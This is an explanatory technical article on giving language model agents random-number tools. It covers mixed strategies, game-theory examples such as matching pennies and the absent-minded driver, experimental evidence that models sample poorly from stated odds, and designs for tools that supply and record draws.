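# Random-number tools for language model agents: supplying, following and auditing a draw

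## Why an agent may need to choose at random

A language model agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action, such as which file to open, which search to run or what price to offer a customer. Usually the agent should take the best action every time, but for some decisions the best rule involves chance, such as "audit this claim with probability 0.25". Game theorists call such a rule a *mixed strategy*. It assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent chooses at random according to those probabilities. Under a *pure strategy*, the agent always takes the same action in the same situation. To follow a mixed strategy, an agent needs a source of randomness. One candidate is a *random-number tool*, a function outside the model that the agent can call to get a random value.

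The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, the *host*, reads that text and carries out any actions in it. A *tool call* is a piece of the model's output, in an agreed format, that names a function for the host to run. The host runs the function and adds the result to the model's *context* (the text the model takes as input), and the model continues from there. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as this loop repeated.

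In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave models such a tool. His `random_uniform()` returns a number drawn uniformly from 0 up to but not including 1. Suppose a model is told to choose A with probability 0.25 and B otherwise. One decision, with a made-up number, runs as follows.

| Stage | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Request | model | `random_uniform()` |
| Returned number | host | 0.6183 |
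| Action | model | B, because 0.6183 is not below 0.25 |

The returned number is the *draw*, and "A if the number is below 0.25, otherwise B" is the *mapping*, the rule that turns a draw into an action. About a quarter of draws fall below 0.25, so an agent that follows the mapping chooses A about a quarter of the time over many decisions. But the model can still answer A when the mapping gives B. Foster's prompt stated that the model's final answer, not the tool's result, was its decision.

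### The randomness a model already has

It may seem odd to bolt a random-number generator onto a system that already uses one. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the output software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

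The software then picks the next token at random with those probabilities. This step is *token sampling*. The number $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-support agent with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
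|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

As the temperature falls towards zero, the top-scoring token takes all the probability.

Token sampling works in nearly the same way as the agent's draw with its tool. The sampling software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one per token, generates a pseudorandom number and selects the token whose piece contains that number. But the lengths of the pieces come from the model's scores, not from the odds in the instructions as they did with the tool. Nothing guarantees that a model told to choose A a quarter of the time will give the token "A" a probability of 0.25.

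Adjusting the temperature does not solve the problem, because it rescales all the scores together. With two options, it can make the split more or less even, but it can never make the lower-scoring option the more likely one. If a model reasons before it answers, that reasoning may also determine the action well before the model writes the token that names it. None of the six models Foster tested reliably matched stated probabilities without a tool.

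### An opponent who learns the pattern

The textbook case for randomizing is matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. If the sides match, player 1 wins a dollar from player 2; if they differ, player 2 wins a dollar from player 1.

| | Player 2 shows Heads | Player 2 shows Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows Heads** | +$1, −$1 | −$1, +$1 |
| **Player 1 shows Tails** | −$1, +$1 | +$1, −$1 |

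Suppose the agent is player 2 and shows Heads with probability $q$. An opponent who always shows Heads wins with probability $q$ and loses with probability $1-q$, so they gain $2q-1$ dollars a round on average. An opponent who always shows Tails gains $1-2q$. An opponent who knows $q$ can pick the better option and gain $|2q-1|$ dollars a round. An agent that shows Heads 70 percent of the time therefore loses 40 cents a round on average, and a fully predictable agent loses a dollar every round. The average loss is zero only when $q = 1/2$, because knowing $q$ then doesn't help the opponent.

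Osborne (2004) gives the full argument in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*. If either player departs from one half, the other has a single best reply and should always play it. But a player who always makes the same choice can be exploited in turn, so the only stable pattern has both players at one half. This is a *mixed-strategy equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own odds. The even mix only protects the agent against an opponent who tries to predict its choices. Against an opponent who already plays one half each way, the agent would earn the same average with any $q$.

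Even if the agent plays each option with the right frequency, the opponent must also be unable to predict its next choice from the earlier ones, so each decision needs a fresh draw. An agent that alternates between Heads and Tails plays each side exactly half the time, but it loses every round to an opponent who has spotted the pattern.

Many games in commercial life have this structure. Foster mentions shops that randomize their sales so that rivals and shoppers cannot anticipate prices, and tax authorities that audit at random to deter evasion. Customers who hand such decisions to language models often run the same model. Each run is a separate *instance*, with its own context and no memory of the others. If the instances share a bias, what an opponent learns by playing against one may help against the rest. Foster suggests this as a possibility, but his experiments used one-shot decisions.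 It is still an open question whether the biases carry over between deployments, or whether adaptive opponents would learn to exploit them.

Osborne also offers an interpretation of the equilibrium that doesn't require anyone to randomize. Half of a large population always shows Heads, the other half always shows Tails, and each opponent meets a random member. A company with thousands of deployed agents might try to copy this by giving each agent a fixed choice. This would work only if opponents could not tell which kind of agent they were facing and the company could give different instances different instructions, which it cannot do when every instance receives the same prompt.

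### Copies that cannot tell themselves apart

Identical prompts can make randomizing worthwhile even without an opponent. For a lone decision-maker with a good memory, some fixed plan always does at least as well as randomizing. But randomizing can do better than any fixed plan when the decision-maker lacks information it held at an earlier decision, which game theorists call *imperfect recall*.

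Imperfect recall can apply to software agents even when the software never forgets anything. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) explains that when users deploy the same agent in many places, it can be useful to treat all the instances as one decision-maker, which "forgets" in the sense that each instance lacks what the others know. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the point to teams that share a goal but can hardly communicate. Sometimes the forgetting is deliberate. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors and must delete what it learned about unsuitable patients.

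The standard example is the absent-minded driver, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads into a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he reaches a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he arrives at one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. Any rule he adopts in the bar must therefore be the same for both exits.

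He has only two fixed rules. If he always exits, he leaves at the first junction and scores 0, and if he always continues, he reaches the motel and scores 1. Neither rule gets him home, because he would have to continue at one junction and exit at another that looks identical.

Now let him continue with probability $p$ at each junction, with a separate random draw each time. He takes the first exit with probability $1-p$, gets home with probability $p(1-p)$, and ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$. His expected payoff is

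$$0\cdot(1-p) + 4\cdot p(1-p) + 1\cdot p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The slope of this curve is $4-6p$, which is zero at $p = 2/3$, and the payoff there is $8/3 - 4/3 = 4/3$.

| Chance of continuing | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

So randomizing beats the best fixed rule by a third. (A fair coin gets him home slightly more often than the optimal odds do, but it also sends him into the disastrous area more often.)

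Randomizing helps the driver only because the formula squares his probability. If a decision-maker can face a given situation only once on any path through the problem, the expected payoff is a straight line in the probability chosen for that situation. The line is highest at one of its ends, so some fixed choice is as good as any gamble. The driver can face the same situation twice on one trip, so his probability is multiplied by itself and the line becomes a curve, which can peak in the middle. Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit the result to a 1957 paper by Isbell, prove that randomizing can beat every fixed plan only in problems with this kind of repetition, which they call absentmindedness.

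All of this assumes that the draws at the two junctions are independent. Suppose instead that the driver tosses a coin once, in the bar, and applies the result at both junctions. He then either exits at the first junction or drives to the motel, and he never gets home. If he continues with probability $p$, his expected payoff is $p$, which cannot exceed the 1 he gets by always continuing. At $p = 2/3$ it is 2/3, half his expected payoff from separate draws with the same odds. Game theory texts often reserve "mixed strategy" for the single toss in the bar and call separate draws at each junction a "behavioral strategy". Both are mixed strategies in the broad sense defined above, but only the second helps the driver. Two instances that receive the same number from a badly built tool have the same problem as the driver who tosses only once.

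Tewolde and colleagues give a more practical example, a content recommender that runs on many people's phones. The phones cannot reach the central system for a day at a time, and the operator wants to learn which content people prefer. A fixed rule shows everyone the same content, so the operator learns very little. If each phone chooses at random, the phones together show a range of content. With two phones and two kinds of content, independent fair draws cover both kinds half the time.

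Before building a tool, a designer can consider a simpler remedy. If each phone can read its own serial number, it can follow the rule "odd numbers show the first kind, even numbers the second". Two phones then cover both kinds whenever one has an odd number and the other an even one, without any randomness. This follows from Piccione and Rubinstein's result, since decision-makers who can tell their situations apart are no longer absent-minded. Random draws are for instances that have no usable label, or whose labels the designer would rather keep out of the prompt.

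A separate dispute is whether the driver still has reason to follow his plan once he is at a junction. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox there. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent.

### Choosing the odds, drawing the number, acting on it

To carry out a mixed strategy, someone has to choose the probability of each action, something has to produce a random value, and the agent has to take the action assigned to that value. A random-number tool only produces the value.

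Choosing the probabilities can be the hardest part. They are obvious in matching pennies because the game is symmetric, but in less symmetric games they are often counterintuitive. A player's equilibrium probabilities depend on the opponent's payoffs, so raising one player's prize can shift the opponent's probabilities and leave that player's own unchanged. For problems with imperfect recall, Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The driver's problem is small enough to solve with school calculus, but a large one may not be.

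Good random numbers do not correct wrong odds. Suppose the driver's tool works perfectly but he swaps the two probabilities, continuing with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. His expected payoff falls from 4/3 to 1, the same as if he had driven straight to the motel.

An error in the last step can be just as hard to notice. Suppose the driver has the right odds but dislikes exiting, and asks for a second number whenever the first one means he should exit. He now continues with probability 8/9 at each junction, and his expected payoff drops to about 1.19. A test of the generator would not detect the problem, because every number he received was sound.

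Foster's experiments show why it is useful to check the steps separately. When the prompt stated the odds and offered the tool, all six models came close to those odds. When the models had to work out how to play a variant of matching pennies, with the same tool available, an opponent could exploit the choices of four of the six.

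## Deciding whether token sampling is good enough

A random-number tool costs an extra turn of the model for each decision, so a designer should first check whether ordinary token sampling will do. That depends on what the random choice is for. It may have to meet up to four requirements:

1. *Correct frequencies.* Over many decisions, the agent takes each action about as often as its stated probability.
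2. *Independence.* Earlier choices carry no information about the next one.
3. *Unpredictability.* Other people cannot forecast the choice better than the odds allow, even if they know the model and the prompt.
4. *A checkable record.* Someone who was not there can confirm later that chance made the choice.

A method can meet some of these requirements and fail others. An agent that alternates between Heads and Tails gets the frequencies exactly right, but its choices aren't independent. An agent that reads its choices off a published table of random digits meets both requirements, but anyone with the same table can predict them. If a person tosses a fair coin alone in a room, the results have the right frequencies and are independent and unpredictable, but an auditor has no record of the tosses to check. Token sampling can't be audited either, because the transcript contains the action but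 no draw to compare it with. Experiments have to test how well it does on frequencies, independence and unpredictability.

### Frequencies

The simplest experiment is to state the odds and count the answers. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told models to return "1" with probability $p$ and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each value of $p$. At $p = 0.45$, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned "1" in 2 percent of calls. Across the whole range, its answers were close to a step function, almost always "0" when $p$ was below one half and almost always "1" when it was above. Seven other models showed the same pattern.

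A preference for particular words does not explain this. At even odds, Gemini 2.5 Pro heavily favored some words, such as "sun" over "moon". But when Yang and Zhang lowered the favored word's stated probability to 49 percent, the model stopped choosing it altogether.

A realistic setting did not help either. In one prompt, a fragment of RNA matched two genes equally well, and the model had to choose one. Of the earlier fragments, 1,000 had come from gene A and 1,500 from the other gene, so the right policy was to choose gene A 40 percent of the time. All five models tested worked this out in their reasoning but almost never chose A.

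If this pattern held, an agent told to audit each claim with probability 0.25 would audit none of them. The absent-minded driver would always continue, so he would do no better than with his best fixed rule.

Models can describe a distribution accurately even when they sample from it poorly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how far GPT-4o's answers were from a target distribution, using total variation distance, which for two options is the difference between the observed and target probabilities. The average distance was 0.03 when the model described the whole distribution in one call. When it gave one sample per call, the distance ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across eight prompts.

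One of those eight prompts took the model step by step through a sampling algorithm. It failed because such an algorithm starts from a random number, and the model had to make one up. In a separate test that asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls.

Jang and colleagues link the problem to instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers have released every training stage, the average distance rose from 0.24 for the raw model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three successive stages. Even the raw models were not reliable samplers, and agents usually run on instruction-tuned models, which are less reliable still.

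Models also sample poorly on tasks other than coin flips. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 sampling tasks, including named statistical distributions, short random programs and list shuffles. Each model was called 100 times per task, and its answers were tested for whether they could plausibly have come from the right distribution. The test was lenient. A model failed a task only when the p-value fell below 0.0001, and samples from the true distributions always passed. No model passed more than 40 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed about 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 percent. Letting models reason first raised some scores, but not by enough to solve the problem.

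### The same models with and without a tool

The most direct evidence on whether a random-number tool is worth having comes from Foster, who gave the same models the same odds with and without one. He ran three models with public weights on his own hardware (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and also tested three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The task had no opponent and no prizes. The prompt offered two letters and gave the probability of one. The nine probabilities he used were 1, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 99 percent, one third and two thirds.

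A model might favor a certain letter or the option listed first, so Foster wrote 12 variants of each prompt, combining three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the probabilities, and both listing orders. Each decision started a new conversation. He collected 40 valid replies per variant from each open model and 10 from each commercial one, for totals of 480 and 120 decisions per probability. In the comparison below, all six models reasoned before they answered. The tool version of the prompt added a paragraph offering `random_uniform()`, with up to four draws per decision.

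His main measure is the *frequency error*, the absolute difference in percentage points between the stated probability and how often a model chose the named letter. The table gives its average over the nine probabilities.

| Model | Without tool | With tool | Perfect randomizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
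| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The last column is there because even a perfect randomizer misses its target in a finite sample. In 120 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads is typically three or four percentage points away from 50 percent. Foster simulated exact play at the same sample sizes he used, and the errors with the tool are about what chance alone would produce.

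Without the tool, the errors are close to those of a step function, which always chooses the more likely letter and splits the even case perfectly. A step function would have an average error of 15.4 points, and Gemini's was 15.5. At unequal odds without the tool, Gemini and Haiku never chose the less likely letter in 960 decisions each. With the tool, Haiku chose it 179 times, against an expected 166.

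Most of the other models scored worse than 15.4 mainly because they also chose unevenly when the odds were even. In that case, Luna chose the named letter 84 percent of the time and Nemotron 90 percent. Gemini chose it 35 percent of the time when it came first and 67 percent when it came second, which averaged to a nearly even 51 percent. A deployed agent usually has one prompt rather than 12, so its error can be larger than an average over wordings suggests.

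Reasoning had mixed effects. Foster also had the three open models answer immediately, without reasoning or a tool. Compared with when they reasoned, Qwen3.8's average error was half as large, at 9.1 points, Gemma 4's was slightly higher, at 18.2, and Nemotron's was much higher, at 29.8.

In this comparison, the tool version also added a paragraph of text and gave the model another turn after the draw, so Foster measured the combined effect of these changes and the number. This matters little to a builder, who would deploy them together anyway. A more important limit is that his prompt stated the odds and the models requested a draw in nearly every decision. In his matching-pennies game, where the prompt did not state the odds, several models often did not use the tool.

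### Independence

Two calls that share no context give independent answers as long as the sampling software uses fresh random numbers for each, though the frequencies of those answers may still be wrong. An agent works in a loop, and its earlier choices usually stay in its context, where they can affect later ones. In principle, the model could use them to correct any drift from the target.

Foster tested this by having each model make ten decisions in a row, without the tool but with a list of its previous choices. At even odds, the history brought five of the six models to between 49 and 55 percent. They got there by alternating, switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, compared with half for a fair coin. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 in 48 for a fair coin.

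With a target of 1/3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 filled a quota. Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times out of ten in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41 of 48. Independent draws would again give about 12. The other four models barely changed at unequal odds and still chose the likelier letter nearly every time.

An opponent could profit from these patterns even when the overall frequencies are right. In matching pennies played for $1 a round, someone who always bets on a switch would gain an average of 60 cents a round against a player who switches 80 percent of the time, and 98 cents against one who switches 99 percent of the time. A quota is just as easy to exploit near its end, because an agent that has used up its three As will choose B from then on.

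Other experiments found the same pattern. When Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers in one call, with a 15 percent chance of "1" for each, most models returned exactly one "1" far more often than the roughly 35 percent of calls expected from independent draws. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 models for sequences of ten random integers from 0 to 10. Random sequences most often contain three repeats, but the instruction-tuned models most often produced none. People make the same mistake when they try to write down random numbers.

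Alternation is acceptable if the only aim is an even split, because a strict quota comes closer to one than chance does. But a counter in the host would do the same job with less computation and without errors in the sequence.

### Unpredictability

Skewed frequencies do the most damage when someone is looking for them. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, calculated that damage for a security patrol. An agent inspects one of four servers on each request, and an attacker picks one to attack. The agent blocks the attack if it inspects that server.

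Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent inspects server $i$. An attack on server $i$ succeeds whenever the agent is looking elsewhere, which happens with probability $1-p_i$. An attacker who has learned the agent's habits will choose the server with the smallest $p_i$, and so succeeds with probability

$$\max_i\,(1-p_i) = 1-\min_i p_i.$$

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/4. The attacker therefore succeeds at least 75 percent of the time, and only a uniform patrol keeps the success rate at 75 percent.

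Gu and colleagues tested this on three Gemini models, with 1,024 independent calls to each. The prompt included an instruction to give each server an equal chance and the reason for doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70 percent of calls and B in 30 percent, and almost never inspected A or D. Applying the formula to the observed frequencies gives an attacker success rate of 99.9 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96.6 percent against Gemini 3 Flash.

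The attacker's success rate here is calculated, without a program learning the pattern by trial and error. The calculation picks the weakest server after the fact, which slightly overstates the attacker's success. Against a truly uniform patrol, it would give between 76 and 77 percent in a sample of this size, instead of 75 percent. This difference is tiny compared with the gap in the results. A uniform patrol stops one attack in four, while Gemini 3.1 Pro would have stopped about one in a thousand, barely more than an agent that always inspected server C.

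West and Potts tested models against an adversary in ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The adversary read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beats the most likely one. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 67 percent of its rounds and won 17 percent. Like the other tuned versions, it was more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base model did better, losing 49 percent and winning 34 percent.

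Few real opponents can read a model's probabilities directly. But anyone who can buy access to the same model and roughly guess the prompt can call it a hundred times and count the outputs, which is enough to reveal a step function.

### Why a higher temperature does not help

Raising the temperature looks like the obvious cure, since it makes less likely tokens more common. With two options, the sampling formula gives

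$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{(z_A-z_B)/T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{z_A-z_B}{\ln(p_A/p_B)}.$$

On some targets, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of more than 14 between GPT-4o's two highest scores. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of $14/\ln(7/3)$, or about 16.5. The interface allows at most 2, which would produce the less likely answer about once in 1,100 calls. Even a gap of 3.75, the smallest they found, would require a temperature of 4.4.

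A custom sampler could set the temperature that high, but the right setting would differ for every prompt and every pair of odds, and it would also apply to every other token the model writes. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10. The answers still failed tests against the target distribution, and the models often did not answer in the required format.

A higher temperature also moves choices towards an even split when the target odds are unequal. Foster found this when he varied the temperature for the three open models answering without reasoning. Qwen3.8's average error fell from 17.6 points at a temperature of 0.25 to 9.1 at 1, then rose to 9.5 at 1.25. At 1.25 it chose the less likely letter in 19.8 percent of decisions at unequal odds, close to the correct 17.3 percent, but those choices were wrongly distributed across the different odds. At 1.5, about 15 percent of its replies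 were unusable. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter at temperatures up to 1.5. Yang and Zhang saw essentially no change in Gemini 2.5 Pro at its maximum temperature of 2.

### A random string in place of a tool

The best alternative without a tool is a prompting method that Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, call SSoT. The prompt tells the model to write a random string first and then to calculate its choice from that string. Suppose the target is A with probability 0.2 and the model writes "k7Q". The standard character codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 3. If a remainder of 0 means A and anything else means B, the model answers B. (A real string would be longer.)

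The method uses token sampling but spreads the choice over many tokens. The remainder of the sum can be close to uniform even if each character is far from uniform. Misaki and Akiba prove a bound for this. If the characters are independent, and the remainder of each one alone is at a total variation distance of 0.3 from uniform, then the remainder of a 20-character sum is within $0.6^{20}$ of uniform, or about 0.00004. Characters that a model writes one after another are not independent, but a second theorem covers correlated strings when a random hash function replaces the sum.

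For a coin with 30/70 odds, SSoT cut DeepSeek-R1's distance from the target from 69.6 to 1.5, measured as Jensen–Shannon divergence in thousandths. A conventional pseudorandom generator scored 1.9 in the same test. GPT-4o improved from 117.3 to 9.6, still much worse than the generator. In rock-paper-scissors against ten bots built to exploit patterns, a model with SSoT roughly broke even over matches of 100 games.

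SSoT needs a model that can do the arithmetic, and Misaki and Akiba warn that models below about 8 billion parameters may fail. It also fails if the model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character of the string. Gu and colleagues found that when models chose their own seed for a generator (the starting value from which it computes its numbers), they kept returning to the same few seeds. A long string protects against this better than a single number, but how much better depends on how varied the strings are, which the builder has to measure for each model. SSoT is also weak as a record, because an auditor can redo the sum but cannot tell whether the string was random or whether the model wrote one that led to the answer it was going to give anyway.

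### When to add a tool

Token sampling is good enough when the aim is variety and nobody can say what the exact odds should be. Gu and colleagues give the example of evolutionary search, in which a model proposes changes to a program and a separate test keeps the good ones. The search needs different proposals, but not in any particular proportions. The same goes for brainstorming names or varying the wording of a message. A batch of outputs is still worth checking, because a model that answers "42" 80% of the time may not supply much variety either.

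Once someone has written down a probability, the default should be to draw with a tool. When there is no opponent, small errors in the odds often matter little. If the absent-minded driver continues with probability 0.60 instead of 0.67, his expected payoff falls only from 1.33 to 1.32. But token sampling rarely produces errors that small, and tends to turn 0.67 into 1. With an opponent, the loss grows in direct proportion to the error. In matching pennies, each percentage point away from one half costs 2 cents a round.

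A builder who wants to avoid the extra turn can test the exact prompt the agent will use, with the options in both orders. For a 50/50 choice, 120 calls give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and 480 calls about 4.5. If the agent will see its own past choices, the test should include them, and the builder should count how often the agent switches between options as well as how often it picks each one. SSoT is a reasonable fallback where the model cannot call tools, if it passes the same test and nobody will need to verify the draw. The tool is worth the extra turn, even when the frequencies look right, if an opponent could gain from predicting the agent or an auditor will ask how it chose.

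## Designing the tool: who sets the odds, who draws, who acts

A builder who has decided to use a tool still has to divide the work between the model and the host. Five designs do this in different ways:

| Design | Draws | Maps the draw to an action | Has the last word on the action | Extra model turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number tool | host | model | model | 1 |
| Weighted-choice tool | host | host | model | 1 |
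| Draw in the prompt | host | model | model | 0 |
| Model-written code | code sandbox | model's code | model | 1 |
| Host-executed choice | host | host | host | 0 |

In all five, the odds can come from the prompt or from the model. The five differ mainly in how much room they leave for an *override*, which means taking an action other than the one the draw and the mapping prescribe. A model that sees the result and then names the action can always name a different one.

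### From a draw to an action

With two actions, the mapping needs only one threshold. With more, it divides the interval from 0 to 1 as token sampling does, with a piece for each action as long as its probability. Suppose three actions have odds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3:

| Action | Probability | Draws that select it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | from 0 up to but not including 0.2 |
| Second | 0.5 | from 0.2 up to but not including 0.7 |
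| Third | 0.3 | from 0.7 up to but not including 1 |

A draw of 0.64 lies between 0.2 and 0.7, so it selects the second action. In general, let $C_k = p_1 + \dots + p_k$ be the running total of the probabilities, with $C_0 = 0$. A draw $u$ selects the action $k$ for which

$$C_{k-1} \le u < C_k.$$

Each piece includes its lower end and excludes its upper end, so a draw that lands on a boundary belongs to only one action.

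Listing the actions in any order gives the right odds, but the order has to be fixed before the draw, because an agent that chooses it after seeing the number can sometimes get the action it prefers. If the second action came first in the table, its piece would run from 0 to 0.5 and the first action's from 0.5 to 0.7, so the same draw of 0.64 would select the first action. In the task where Foster stated the odds, the models usually gave the named letter the lower end of the interval, but 232 of Gemma 4's 4,320 decisions fit only a mapping that gave it the upper end.

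A correct mapping can still produce the wrong odds if the draw is too coarse. Suppose a tool returns two decimals, giving 100 equally likely draws from 0.00 to 0.99, and the rule is "choose A if the draw is below 1/3". The 34 values from 0.00 to 0.33 pass, so the agent chooses A 34 percent of the time. That may not matter much, but the same fault is serious for rare actions. If A should have a probability of 0.001, only 0.00 passes, so the agent chooses A 1 percent of the time, ten times as often as it should. With six decimals, the error in the probability is never more than one in a million.

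Another fault comes from using remainders. Random sources often supply bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A programmer may pick one of three options by dividing the byte by 3 and taking the remainder. But the 256 possible bytes don't divide evenly into three groups, so 86 leave a remainder of 0, while 85 leave 1 and 85 leave 2. The bias tends to grow with the number of options. With 100 options, the remainders from 0 to 55 each come from three bytes and the others from two, so some options are one and a half times as likely as others.

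To give three options equal odds, the tool should discard the byte 255 whenever it comes up and draw another, which leaves 85 byte values for each option. This differs from a *re-roll*, which means asking for another draw after seeing the first and acting on the later one. The rule for discarding 255 is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on which option anyone wants. The discarding should happen inside the tool, hidden from the model.

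### The number tool

Foster's `random_uniform()` takes no arguments and returns only a number. A version for deployment needs a little more:

```
draw_uniform(decision_id)
  returns   decision_id, draw
  draw      six decimals, 0.000000 to 0.999999
  limit     one draw per decision_id;
            a repeated call returns the same draw
```

The host should issue the decision identifiers, because an agent that invents its own can get another draw by naming a new decision. One draw per decision is usually enough. Foster allowed four, but only two of his six models ever used more than one, and they did so in a total of 47 decisions.

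This design works for amounts as well as lists of actions. If an agent should quote a price anywhere between $10 and $20 with equal likelihood, a draw of 0.64 gives $16.40.

The model has to keep track of the odds, compare them with the number and write the matching action. All of Foster's models did this well when the prompt stated the odds. It is riskier when the model works out the odds itself, because the software that formats text for Gemma 4 and Nemotron removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns. After the draw, the model sees its earlier visible text and the number, but not the reasoning in which it may have calculated the odds. A builder can avoid this by having the agent write the odds, and which numbers map to which actions, in its visible message before it calls the tool. This also helps anyone who later checks the draw.

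The format of the request can also cause errors. Foster's three open models had to request a draw by writing a set phrase on the last line of a message. In Nemotron's first run, only 85.5 percent of the first 3,024 decisions were valid, mostly because replies hit the length limit or ended with the request in Markdown, such as bold. Foster restarted the run with a higher limit and a host that accepted requests in Markdown, which made up 868 of Nemotron's 12,541 requests. A model's built-in tool-calling format, where it has one, is safer.

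The number tool leaves the model a lot of room to override the draw. The model sees the number before it names an action, and the number alone doesn't show which action the model should have taken. To spot an override, a checker also needs the odds and the mapping from numbers to actions.

### The weighted-choice tool

In this design, the model sends the tool a list of options with their weights, and the tool returns one of them:

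```
choose(decision_id, options, total)
  options   list of (action_id, weight), whole-number weights
  checks    at least two options, no repeated action_id,
            no negative weight, weights add up to total
  returns   decision_id, draw, selected action_id
  limit     one result per decision_id
```

For the odds 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the model sends weights of 2, 5 and 3 and a total of 10. The tool draws a whole number from 0 to 9 and assigns 0 and 1 to the first action, 2 to 6 to the second, and 7 to 9 to the third. Whole-number weights can represent thirds exactly, since three equal options can each have a weight of 1.

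The host now does the mapping, so a small model can use the tool even if it is bad at arithmetic, and both precision faults can be fixed once, in code. The model can still make mistakes in the list. Suppose it leaves out the third action and sends only the weights 2 and 5. A tool that rescales whatever it receives would pick the first action 29 percent of the time and the second 71 percent, and nobody would notice that the third was missing. If the model still sends 10 in the `total` field, the tool can reject the call and return an error showing that the weights add up to 7. This check cannot catch wrong weights that add up to the correct total.

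Like the number tool, this design takes one extra turn. The model can still take a different action, but an override is much easier to see because the result includes the action that was drawn. If the host knows which actions belong to the decision, it can also block the others.

The weighted-choice tool has less direct evidence behind it than the number tool. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampler that keeps its state between calls, but only as a hypothesis, and Foster tested only the plain number. Its advantages are that the model has one less step to carry out and that it leaves a clearer record.

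### A draw in the prompt

The host can avoid the extra turn by drawing a number in advance and putting it in the prompt. Gu and colleagues tested whether models can use such a number. In one prompt, they gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked for a uniform choice among seven colors. The model divided the interval from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and found that the number fell in the fifth, which was purple. It then checked this by computing 0.639 × 7 ≈ 4.47, which lies between 4 and 5 and so also falls in the fifth part.

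They also asked for values from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. This mapping is harder because the model has to find the point on the curve that has a fraction $u$ of the distribution below it. For a draw of 0.025, that point is about 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, so with a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1 the answer is about −24.96.

The table shows how well six sizes of Qwen3 sampled uniformly from the digits 0 to 9 and from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sizes are in billions of parameters. Each entry is a p-value, the probability that correct sampling would fit the target at least as badly as the model's answers did. Gu and colleagues counted any value above 0.05 as a pass.

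| Model size | Uniform choice among ten | Gaussian value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 | almost 0 |
| 1.7B | 0.0002 | almost 0 |
| 4B | 0.23 | almost 0 |
| 8B | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14B | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32B | 0.23 | 0.78 |

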